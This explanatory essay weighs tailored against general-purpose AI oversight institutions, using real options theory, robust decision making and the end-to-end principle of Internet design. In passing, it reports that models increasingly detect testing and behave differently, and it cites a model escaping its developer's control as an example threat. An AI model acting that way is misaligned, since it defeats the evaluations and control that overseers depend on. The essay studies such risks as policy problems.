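# Designing AI oversight institutions for an unknown future

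## The choice between general-purpose and tailored oversight

AI oversight infrastructure consists of the standing bodies, duties, channels and tools that let people outside an AI company test its systems, receive reports about them and learn when something goes wrong. Examples include government institutes that examine new models, laws that require developers to publish safety documents, and databases of accident reports. Much of this is recent. Several developers began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. Oversight focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which several laws define by the amount of computation used to train them.

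The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. A new agency then has to hire specialists and settle on methods. By the time it works well, it may face a different danger from the one its founders had in mind. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, The Regulatory Review, 2026) gives an example from the early days of steam trains, when authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. The designers of AI oversight can tailor institutions to the dangers that experts now expect, or they can build institutions that would also be useful against dangers nobody has yet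 described.

### What oversight produces

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it fails. Some are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Others use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers. A red team may consist of experts in one field, such as biology, or it may search for faults without a set subject. Companies and governments rely partly on these results when they decide whether a model is fit for release. Bengio and colleagues warn that the tests miss risks from new kinds of use, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A test that finds no faults is also weak evidence of safety, because red teams with little access or money often overlook them.

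Routine reporting produces a written record of a developer's practices. A "model card" or "system card" describes how the company trained and tested a particular model, and a transparency report covers its risk management more broadly. At least 20 developers have published such reports under a G7 framework. Developers write these documents themselves, and outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow their safety frameworks.

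Incident reporting documents events in which the development or use of AI directly or indirectly caused harm. Some reporting systems also collect near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, provided that the people who notice them have somewhere to report them.

### Breadth and size are separate choices

A threat model describes specifically who or what could cause harm, by what route, and how badly. For example, a person without laboratory training could use a chatbot to learn how to grow and release a pathogen, then release it and kill thousands. Oversight is tailored if its designers built it around one or a few named threat models. It is general-purpose if people can use it against many threats, including ones nobody had named when it was designed.

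Most AI companies' own safety frameworks lean towards tailored oversight. Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks of 12 developers and find that most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. A few also cover other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale in Nvidia's framework and child sexual exploitation in Cohere's.

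Infrastructure can also be minimal or extensive. It is minimal if the shared part does as little as possible and leaves the rest to be added later or by others. Breadth and size vary independently, so four combinations are possible, and the table gives an invented example of each.

| | Minimal | Extensive |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | A public inbox that accepts a short account of any harm involving AI, dates it and forwards it | An agency that may inspect any AI developer, demand documents and order changes in response to any serious danger |
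| Tailored | A one-line duty to tell the health ministry when a model gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent | A secure laboratory, with its own biologists and licensing powers, that tests models only for help with biological weapons |

Older fields of regulation have examples of the extensive kinds of oversight. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the European Union's meat inspection, in which farmers and abattoirs must exchange information about each other's animals, and a sign of particular bacteria, such as salmonella, leads to further examination. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has a much wider remit, though it is general-purpose only within finance. It covers banks, several kinds of insurer and most of the country's pension funds. It expects managers to identify the risks in their own businesses, and their arrangements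 for managing those risks are reviewed every three years to check that they are still appropriate.

People debating AI oversight can easily confuse the two properties. An objection to a large agency's cost or power does not apply to the inbox in the table, even though it is just as broad. The best-known design that is both general and minimal is the Internet, whose engineers followed the end-to-end principle and left functions that need knowledge of the application to the communicating endpoints.

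### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Law changes more slowly than technology, a mismatch known as the pacing problem. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in 2011, with robotics and biotechnology among the examples, according to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). The problem has already affected rules for frontier AI, some of which apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since improved models considerably by letting them use more computation when answering, which a training threshold does not count.

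Writers disagree about the remedy. A commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes lawmakers as choosing between premature regulation and endless study, and argues that premature regulation does more damage. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, prefers soft law (guidelines, codes and standards without direct legal force), but only as the least bad instrument. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* compares regulators to firms that hold real options, which are rights but not obligations to act later, and adds that more than 500 US federal documents already bear on AI. The regulatory gap is therefore narrower than a search for AI statutes would suggest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that the larger danger is the rush to govern new things, which may make the law less durable and less general. On this view, lawmakers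 have less need to keep up with each generation of products if their rules are broad enough to outlast several.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that legislatures need not choose between acting early and waiting, because they can amend rules they have already passed. But they concede that agreement on a rule is hard to reach, so rules tend to stay the same even when the evidence has changed.

The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, firms, customers and whole industries have arranged themselves around the technology and have reasons to defend it. Shen (2026)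 argues that AI makes both halves of the dilemma worse because developers revise it so quickly, its workings are opaque, and it spreads across many sectors at once.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer those with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. If that cost is unknown, he advised favouring options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital and specialised infrastructure, because they may be economical while all goes well but are very expensive to correct. Genus and Stirling note that he said little about who should take part in such corrections or how they would gain influence.

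His advice concerned technologies such as nuclear power and high-rise housing, but it applies to oversight bodies too. A specialised testing laboratory takes a long time to set up and needs expensive equipment, and after some years its staff and contractors have an interest in its survival. If its threat model turns out to be wrong, the government faces the second half of the dilemma again, because its own institution has become hard to change.

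The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed some forty years of mostly environmental and safety regulation and found that control had usually caught up where the mechanism of harm was familiar, even if the technology was new. For example, regulators know what combustion emits and where the pollutants go, whatever the engine. Control also succeeded in nuclear power and aviation, despite poor knowledge of how a disaster might unfold, because the facilities were few or highly standardised, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Control was harder where the mechanism of harm was newly discovered, such as the formation of smog from car exhaust, or where the technology had no clear boundary. Parson places AI in the latter group. The name of such a technology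 covers many activities with different risks, so a rule that applies to everything under that name covers too much or too little.

Existing expertise applies to some AI risks more than others. An AI-assisted biological attack would still depend on pathogens and laboratory materials that specialists understand. The effect of long chatbot conversations on a lonely teenager is much less like anything regulators have measured before.

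### Risk and deep uncertainty

How far designers should trust a list of expected dangers depends on what kind of uncertainty they face. The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. If one in a thousand houses burns down each year, an insurer of 10,000 houses can expect about ten fires a year and set its premiums accordingly. When a situation is largely unique, there is no such group, and Knight called this "uncertainty".

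Deep uncertainty is a related modern term for when people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also applies the term to disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results.

The difference between risk and deep uncertainty matters because much regulation assumes risk. Risk-based regulation, which became popular in Britain in the 1990s as a cure for over-regulation, directs an agency's effort to where the danger is greatest. In the simplest version, the agency estimates the probability *p* of each danger and the loss *L* if it occurs, then ranks the dangers by expected loss, *p* × *L*. Under deep uncertainty there is no agreed value for *p*, and some dangers are missing from the list. Fry, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, argues that this is true of certain AI technologies. Xavier (2026), in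 *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points to OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from a slowdown to a marked acceleration and have no probabilities attached.

Some AI dangers are less obscure. Fraud with AI-generated content already happens often enough to be counted, although systematic figures are still scarce. Knight himself allowed that whether the odds are measurable makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated decision. A minister who must choose this year which laboratory to fund will act on some guess about probabilities, whether or not they state it.

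An institution is vulnerable when it depends on a guess about the future. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that under deep uncertainty, policies that predict first and then act fail either because the parties cannot agree on a forecast and do nothing, or because they agree on one and the plan stops working when events depart from it. The paper describes an alternative, Robust Decision Making, which tests a proposed policy against hundreds of plausible futures to find out where it fails. This method does not inherently favour general-purpose designs, because a narrow measure may pass in most of the futures if the one danger it addresses appears in most of them.

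### The best case for each design

Tailored oversight can make dangers easier to detect. A biologist who knows that the concern is a novice growing a pathogen can write test questions about the steps at which novices usually fail and decide beforehand which score should cause alarm, but nobody can write such a test for harm in general. Naming the danger also makes duties clearer. A company can tell whether it must report a nerve agent recipe, and a court can tell whether it did, but people can dispute what counts as a "serious problem". Mengesha, who criticises policies that treat each hazard separately, concedes that the blurred boundaries of AI harms make it hard to standardise as older regimes do, for example with a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. It is also easier for legislators to hold a body with one task accountable, because they can ask whether it has done that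 task. Parson favours broader regulatory authority for the hardest cases, but accepts that it would shift some power from elected institutions to technical experts and raise questions of legitimacy.

The case for general-purpose oversight rests on dangers that fall between specialists' categories or outside them. Mengesha lists several for which company frameworks lack explicit triggers, including a cyberattack that goes on to compromise biosafety in a laboratory, and a model that escapes its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Specialists in biological weapons might reasonably consider the second outside their remit, while a general incident channel could at least take in the report. An inspector looking only for poisons would likewise have had no reason to stop chlorofluorocarbons, which were in wide use before chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone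 layer. A general body can also move its staff from a fading threat to a new one without waiting for another statute. Xavier wants public institutions to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. That readiness costs money in years when nothing unexpected happens, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how wrong the forecasts are likely to be and how much it would cost to rebuild a specialised body later.

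## How real options valuation prices flexibility

Real options valuation estimates the value of being able to change course later. It grew out of the theory of financial options. A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, the exercise price, for a limited time. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it for less than it is worth; otherwise the holder lets the option lapse and loses only what the option cost. A real option works the same way, except that the holder may buy, expand or abandon a real asset, such as a factory, an oil field or a government laboratory.

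### Origins in finance and conservation

Stewart Myers, a finance scholar at MIT, came to the idea while trying to explain why companies borrow less than the tax system encourages them to. *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) divided a firm's market value into the value of the assets it already has, V(A), and the present value of its opportunities to invest later, V(G). Each opportunity resembles a call option whose exercise price is the money the firm would have to invest. The published version (Myers, 1977) called these opportunities "real options".

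Myers also showed that a firm may leave a valuable option unused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 100 and produces an asset worth 120, but the firm already owes its lenders 40. The shareholders would put in 100 and keep only 80 after repaying the debt, so they reject the project even though it would create 20 of value. An option's value therefore depends partly on who decides whether to use it and what they have already promised to others.

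Environmental economists had reached a related result in 1974. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner does not mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) similarly held that efficient policy in such cases generally restricts the irreversible activity to some extent. They called what a decision-maker gains by keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

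Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory for firms in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared a simple version of their model with the environmental one and found the two formally equivalent, although the OECD chapter cites later work that treats them as distinct but related. In Fisher's version there are two periods, and B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits without and with the project. The value of being able to wait is

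E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E means the probability-weighted average. The left-hand term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the facts, and the right-hand term is what they can expect if they choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who has learned the facts can always make the same choice as before.

### Why an option needs irreversibility, uncertainty and information

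Fisher presents Dixit and Pindyck's own example of a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 and the discount rate is 10 per cent (these figures are invented). A widget sells for 100 this year. Next year the price either rises to 150 or falls to 50, with equal odds, and stays there.

If the firm builds now, it can expect 100 this year and an average of 100 in every later year, which is worth 1,100 today. The net gain is 100, so under the usual rule in investment appraisal the firm should build. But if the firm waits a year and the price rises, the factory will be worth 1,650, so the firm will build it and gain 650. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only 550 and the firm will not build. The average gain is 325, or about 295 in today's money, so waiting is worth almost three times as much as building at once.

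This advantage disappears if any one of three conditions is missing:

- **Uncertainty.** If the price is sure to stay at 100, building now gains 100 and building next year gains only 91 in today's money.
- **Information.** If the price will move but the firm must decide next year without seeing it, the average gain from waiting is again 91.
- **Irreversibility.** If the firm can sell the factory back next year for the full 1,000, building now is worth about 305, slightly more than waiting, because the firm earns a year's income and can still undo the decision.

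The OECD chapter draws the same lesson about information: if nothing can resolve the ignorance, delay gains nothing.

How long it pays to wait can be surprising. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, used the example of a canal through Everglades National Park, which would permanently damage the park. In their basic model, a project costs a fixed amount F, and the value of its benefits drifts randomly from year to year. The best policy is to invest once the benefits reach

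F × ε / (ε − 1),

where ε is the solution above 1 to ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ. Here σ² measures how much the benefits fluctuate, α is their average growth and ρ is the discount rate. With σ² = 0.02, α = 0 and ρ = 0.02, ε equals 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Under the same assumptions, a project that would only break even today is still worth 25 cents for each dollar it would cost, because the owner may later find it profitable.

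The early environmental results covered only all-or-nothing decisions or benefits that rise in a straight line, while governments can set an agency's budget at any level. Later theorists doubted that the preference for flexibility held for such choices. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it holds widely, and that the two genuine exceptions it examines are probably unimportant in practice.

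The measured value of flexibility varies a good deal. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three-quarters of what they would pay on average for the cleanup.

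### A worked example with three threats

The same reasoning applies to the choice between tailored and general-purpose oversight. In this invented example, exactly one of three threats will arrive. Threat A has a probability of 0.5, B of 0.3 and C of 0.2. A government can build one of three systems.

| System | Cost now | Cost later | Harm averted | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to A | 10 | None | 100 if A comes, otherwise 0 | 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 |
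| Full general | 20 | None | 70 whichever comes | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Minimal, adapted later | 5 | 15 once the threat is known | 80 whichever comes | 80 − 5 − 15 = 60 |

The tailored system is the most effective against A, but it is useless half the time. The minimal system does best overall because the government postpones most of the spending until it knows which threat it faces. If the government had to adapt the minimal system before knowing the threat, it would prepare for A and avert 80 only half the time. Assuming the adapted system did nothing against B or C, its value would be 0.5 × 80 − 5 − 15 = 20. Learning the threat before adapting is therefore worth 40.

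So far the example assumes that the government gets a warning and can act on it. Let q be the probability that the harm gives no usable warning, or that the body cannot act in time. The minimal system then averts only 10, and the government does not spend the later 15. Its expected value becomes

(1 − q)(80 − 15) + 10q − 5 = 60 − 55q.

Starting with the minimal system is worth less than building the full general system when the chance of failure, q, exceeds about 0.18, and less than building the tailored one when q exceeds about 0.36.

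The best choice also depends on p, the probability of A. The tailored system is worth 100p − 10, so it beats the full general system when p exceeds 0.6. It beats the minimal system when p exceeds 0.7 if warning is certain, and at a lower p when q is higher. A government that is fairly confident about which danger is coming should therefore tailor its oversight, and the case for this is stronger if the danger is likely to arrive suddenly.

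These results depend heavily on the invented inputs. If the full general system averted 60 instead of 70, it would only match the tailored one. Engineers face similar trade-offs when they leave functions out of a shared system so that users can add them later, which is why Mark Gaynor and Scott Bradner have applied real options theory to the Internet's design.

### What counts as the option in AI policy

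Writers on AI policy disagree about what a government has to do to hold an option. In an essay, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that a regulator has one until it acts. On this view, the full value of a new rule includes its effect on regulators' later freedom to choose, so a rule with modest benefits today may not be worth making yet. AEI acknowledges that the regulator's flexibility creates uncertainty for companies, some of which ask for federal rules to reduce their legal risk, but says that hurried state laws could leave everyone worse off.

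Other writers think that a government has to buy its options. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) explains why firms may have to spend money early. A firm that could simply react when information arrived would not need to invest beforehand, but its later opportunities depend on what it has already built. Likewise, a government that could hire biologists and arrange secure access to AI models in the week it needed them would have no reason to pay for them now. *Radical Optionality* combines both views, advising governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate later.

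In the worked example, suppose the government does nothing now, and building a system from scratch after the threat appears would cost 20 and avert 80. If w is the chance that this system comes too late to help at all, doing nothing is worth (1 − w)(80 − 20) = 60 − 60w. This formula is almost the same as the minimal system's, 60 − 55q, so spending 5 early is worthwhile mainly if it makes q much smaller than w. If w is 0.5 and q is 0.1, doing nothing is worth 30 and the minimal system is worth 54.5.

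AEI has a reason to think w is low, since existing regulators can recall products and enforce consumer protection law. Those powers are useful when investigators can identify a defective product and the company can withdraw it, but less useful against a harm that nobody is measuring. AEI also holds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That view is in tension with the advice to wait, because someone has to pay for detection before the danger appears.

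Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that the case for delaying AI adoption until people understand its harms depends on how regulators learn about those harms. If they learn from real-world use, that generally favours faster adoption, and a pause to study the technology may stop the evidence from arriving. This also strengthens the case for incident reporting, because regulators learn little from use if nobody tells them what went wrong.

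The largest disagreement is over which mistakes are irreversible. Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied cases in which action did the permanent damage, and AEI applies the same pattern to legislation. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, examined a case in which inaction does the damage, which they called a "sin of omission". Pollution can permanently wipe out a lake's trout, even if the water later becomes clean. The value of flexibility favours acting early here, because a government that controls pollution now can lift the controls if it finds that the lake was safe.

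AI policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall all the copies. Legislators may also find a licensing law hard to repeal, because institutions become entrenched just as technologies do. The OECD chapter discusses the same difficulty in climate policy, where the money spent on controls may be unrecoverable and the warming may be irreversible. It recommends that the calculation include the damage done while waiting. Real options theory by itself therefore favours neither regulation nor delay.

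Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, try to combine caution with flexibility. Because AI might cause "near-existential harm", they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, in line with the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full certainty is not a reason to postpone protection. They also treat the regulatory framework as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, which requires officials to keep monitoring the technology and to reopen decisions when new evidence appears.

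The two ideas are compatible only if the rules are easy to relax. A cautious rule that legislators can loosen in a year preserves most of their options, but one that takes a decade to repeal may remove the flexibility it was supposed to protect. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation, with periodic review and updating, as the default for new technologies. For extreme risks, it also recommends specifying the danger first and then planning for it with scenarios.

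### The limits of the method

All these calculations need probabilities, and often a measure of how much values fluctuate. A trader can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but nobody has a comparable record for a danger that has never occurred. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) list six factors that determine an option's value and consider four especially hard to specify for strategic investments: the value of the underlying asset, the exercise price, the time to expiry and the volatility. They add that real options suit risks with a known distribution much better than Knightian uncertainty, where the distribution is unknown.

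The OECD chapter argues that the framework can remain useful because waiting may reveal better probabilities. Another partial answer is breakeven analysis, which Gibson and Tang include among their methods. The analyst asks how likely a harm would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost, rather than how likely the harm is. In the worked example, 0.18 and 0.6 are breakeven points. Officials who disagree about the exact value of q may still agree that it is well above or below 0.18.

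#### Options that nobody abandons or uses

Adner and Levinthal's main objection is that organisations find it hard to abandon projects. The holder of a share option watches a market price, cannot change it, and faces a fixed expiry date. The managers of a research project can change its goals, try another market or ask for more time. If they miss a target, that does not prove they would miss it with another year's funding. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Senior executives with many projects may be willing to drop one, but the managers running it have their careers at stake. Staff at one high-technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but repeatedly reprieved.

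If managers rarely abandon projects, a valuation that assumes they will is too high. To prevent this, Adner and Levinthal propose setting narrow goals, deadlines and stopping criteria in advance, even though this sacrifices some discoveries made along the way.

Oversight bodies have the same problem. An institute that tests whether AI models help with biological weapons, and finds that they don't, can reasonably argue that next year's models will be more capable. A sunset clause, which closes a body unless legislators renew it, would provide an expiry date. General-purpose bodies are harder to close than tailored ones because there is always another danger they might help with. That breadth is also the reason for having them, so their sponsors need a way to judge in quiet years whether they are still worth the money.

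McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility, since an organisation may also change a project's scale or put it to a different use. For example, the owner of a power station that can burn several fuels benefits from being able to switch between them while keeping it open. They also object to fixed criteria for stopping, because people set these before they have learned from the project. They blame management, not the theory, for the failure to end bad projects. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answer that these critics treat a real strategic trade-off as a simple implementation problem.

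In the worked example, the minimal system is valuable because the government can adapt it, so McGrath and colleagues are right that an option does not have to depend on abandonment. Adner and Levinthal's objection applies if no threat arrives for a long time and the body starts looking for new work to justify its budget.

The opposite failure is that nobody uses the option when the time comes. An agency may have the evidence for a binding rule, but its minister may have promised industry not to make one, much as the shareholders in Myers's example turn down a good project because of existing debt. Such cases count toward q, and early warning alone will not reduce q if the people who receive it lack the authority or the will to act.

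#### Upkeep and catastrophe

Keeping an option open also costs money. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, systems for monitoring AI decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Suppose the minimal body needs an extra 1 a year, while the full general system's cost of 20 already includes upkeep. Ignoring discounting, ten quiet years would erase the minimal body's advantage. The government could save the money by cutting staff, but then q would rise. Larger systems usually need more upkeep, so this is an argument for including the full cost of every design, not an argument against minimal designs in particular.

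Catastrophes are a harder problem because they can end the chance to learn. McDonald and Siegel consider an opportunity whose value may suddenly drop to zero. This possibility has the same effect as a higher discount rate and makes waiting less attractive. In the earlier calculation, the investor waited until benefits were twice the cost. With a 2 per cent annual chance that the opportunity vanishes, the threshold falls to about 1.64 times the cost. A government should therefore be readier to build a safeguard early if the disaster it guards against would make it pointless.

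Mengesha makes a related point about institutions. Older safety regimes learned by doing, but greater potential harm and shorter response times make that undesirable or impossible. A report described by Krishnamurthy in *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report* likewise cautions that governments may face existential or unacceptable risks if they wait for complete information. This does not show that every measure should come early, because officials who do not know which safeguard would work may pay for the wrong one and still face the danger with less money to address it.

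### Robust decision making when probabilities are missing

If people cannot agree on probabilities, they can use robust decision making, the stress-testing method that Mengesha proposes for AI policy. Lempert and Popper developed it at the RAND Corporation from the early 1990s, while working on climate change and eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. Analysts look for actions that would do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. They then use the test results to identify the scenarios that matter most for the choice (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

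The three systems can illustrate the logic on a small scale. One way to compare them is by regret, the difference between a system's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. The table shows each system's net value, with its regret in brackets.

| Future | Tailored to A | Full general | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comes, with usable warning | 90 (0) | 50 (40) | 60 (30) |
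| A comes, without usable warning | 90 (0) | 50 (40) | 5 (85) |
| B or C comes, with usable warning | −10 (70) | 50 (10) | 60 (0) |
| B or C comes, without usable warning | −10 (60) | 50 (0) | 5 (45) |

The full general system has the smallest maximum regret, at 40, against 70 for the tailored system and 85 for the minimal one. It is therefore the safest choice for a government that wants to avoid a very poor result, but the minimal system has the highest expected value when warning is certain.

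The table also shows where each design fails, so its designers can improve it. The minimal system does badly when harm comes without usable warning. Suppose the government could spend another 5 on an emergency plan that raises the harm averted in those cases from 10 to 45. The system's largest regret would fall from 85 to 55. A real study would repeat this process with many more futures and several measures of success.

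Regret doesn't depend on how likely each future is. If almost everyone agreed that A was coming, it would be strange to reject the tailored system because of its poor result against B. The analysis also covers only the futures someone has put into it, so a computer model can miss a danger nobody imagined as easily as a list of threats can. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and involving experts, decision-makers and the public, which may at least widen the range of futures they consider.

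Once the weak points are clear, officials can use probabilities again. Officials who cannot forecast the next AI danger may still be able to judge whether harms come without warning often enough to rule out a minimal system. Incident records or rehearsals could help them decide.

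## The end-to-end principle and the minimal Internet

Under the end-to-end principle, the computers at the two ends of a connection handle functions that need knowledge of a particular application, such as checking that a file has arrived intact. The network between them does little more than carry data. Engineers first used the principle to decide where to put error checks. Later writers also credited it with helping the Internet support uses that nobody had planned, which makes it relevant to institutions that must deal with unknown threats.

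### Origins in packet switching

In the 1960s the British computer scientist Donald Davies helped develop packet switching, in which computers split a message into small blocks, called packets, and send them separately. In a 1967 paper he assumed that users would supply their own error control, which would reveal a missing packet, so it was acceptable for the network to lose one occasionally.

The designers of the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, wanted the network itself to guarantee delivery. Each switching computer kept a copy of a packet until the next computer confirmed receiving it. The designers expected errors only on the lines between the switches, but by 1973 they had to accept that the switches and other equipment introduced errors too.

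CYCLADES, a French research network directed by Louis Pouzin, was the first to make the attached computers, or hosts, responsible for reliable delivery. Its switches forwarded packets without guaranteeing delivery, and the hosts detected gaps and resent missing data, so the switches could be much simpler. The network was first demonstrated in November 1973, with three hosts and one switch. It closed by 1981, after the state telecommunications monopoly objected to the government funding a competitor to its own network. By then the Internet's designers had adopted the same division of labour between hosts and switches.

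### The file-transfer example

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark named the principle at a conference in Paris in 1981 and published a revised version three years later. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain it with the task of copying a file from computer A to computer B:

1. On A, a file-transfer program reads the file from the disk.
2. The program passes the data to A's communication system, which splits it into packets.
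3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. B's communication software unpacks the data and gives it to the half of the file-transfer program that runs there.
5. That half of the program writes the file to B's disk.

Something can go wrong at every step of a file transfer between two computers. A disk may return the wrong data, a program may copy it incorrectly, and a processor or memory chip may briefly fail. The network may lose, alter or duplicate packets, and either computer may crash partway through.

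One remedy is to strengthen each step separately, for example by doing everything three times. This takes a lot of extra work, and it works only if all the software is correct, including programs that the file-transfer programmer did not write. The alternative is a single check at the end. A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if they do. After the transfer, B reads the new copy back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers differ, the computers try again.

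Even if the network's operator guarantees perfect transmission, the program still needs its final check to catch errors that arise elsewhere, and that check would have caught the network's errors anyway. A more reliable network means fewer repeated attempts, but it doesn't make the final copy more likely to be correct.

A fault at MIT showed what can happen without the final check. Several local networks there were connected by gateways, computers that forward packets from one network to another. The system checked each packet on every hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this made the whole journey safe. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers repeatedly sent the source files of an operating system through it, and some of the files were corrupted. Their owners had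 to repair them by comparing them by hand with old printed listings.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" argues that some functions can be implemented "completely and correctly" only with the knowledge and help of the application at the endpoints. An incomplete version inside the network may still improve performance.

That improvement can be large. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete about 37 per cent of the time, so a program that resends the whole file after each failure needs about 2.7 attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would need about 23,000 attempts. Either the network or the endpoints can avoid most of this waste by checking and resending smaller portions. Saltzer and colleagues treat the choice between them as a performance trade-off. A function inside the network may be faster, but it adds overhead for every application,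 including those that don't need it, and the network often has too little information to perform it well.

The same reasoning applies to confirmations. The ARPANET sent a confirmation when a message reached the destination computer, but this was of little use to applications. The sending application needed confirmation that the computer had acted on the message, and only the receiving application could provide it.

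How much reliability the network should provide also depends on who or what is at the endpoints. In a live telephone call, waiting for the network to resend damaged packets disrupts the conversation, and a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. Someone playing back a recorded message cannot ask, and a short delay in storing the message does no harm, so extra reliability in the network becomes useful. Saltzer and colleagues therefore call the principle a guideline rather than an absolute rule.

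### From correct functions to unforeseen uses

The 1984 paper says little about future uses. It observes that designers often specify a network before they know its applications, and may be tempted to "help" by building in too much. The same three researchers, Reed, Saltzer and Clark, gave this point much more weight in 1998. They wrote in *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments* that a lower layer should support the widest possible variety of services, to permit applications that nobody can anticipate. They also gave a stricter test, under which a function should be added to a layer only if all of the layer's users need it and the layer can provide it completely.

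Their main evidence was the World Wide Web. They argued that the Internet would never have enabled the experiments that led to the Web if its designers had optimised it for telephone-style connections, as the designers of some rival networks did with theirs. Building a complex function into a network improves it for one set of uses but raises the cost of others that may turn out to be more valuable. Leaving the function out, they wrote, has the benefit of "preserving low-cost options to innovate outside the network". They did not calculate the value of these options, which Gaynor and Bradner later tried to do.

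David Isenberg of AT&T reached a similar conclusion in "The Rise of the Stupid Network", an essay criticising the telephone industry's "Intelligent Network". Reed and colleagues described the essay as an entertaining reinvention of their argument. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Lawrence Lessig brought the idea into a policy dispute over open access to broadband networks. In *The End of End-to-End* (2001), they argued that the Internet's extraordinary growth and innovation depended crucially on its architecture, and that proposals to change it therefore deserved scepticism.

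In *Internet Architecture and Innovation* (2010), Barbara van Schewick, another legal scholar, calls the original argument about implementing functions correctly the "narrow version" and the later argument about general-purpose networks the "broad version". Her summary of the book for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2010) stressed that new applications could run on the original network without any changes to it. Writing for Stanford Law School, she describes a network built on the broad version as "application-blind", because its operators cannot see which applications people are using and so cannot control them. Reed saw more continuity between the two versions, and in a mailing-list post, *Protocols breaking the end-to-end argument*, he described the 1998 paper as refining the point of the first one.

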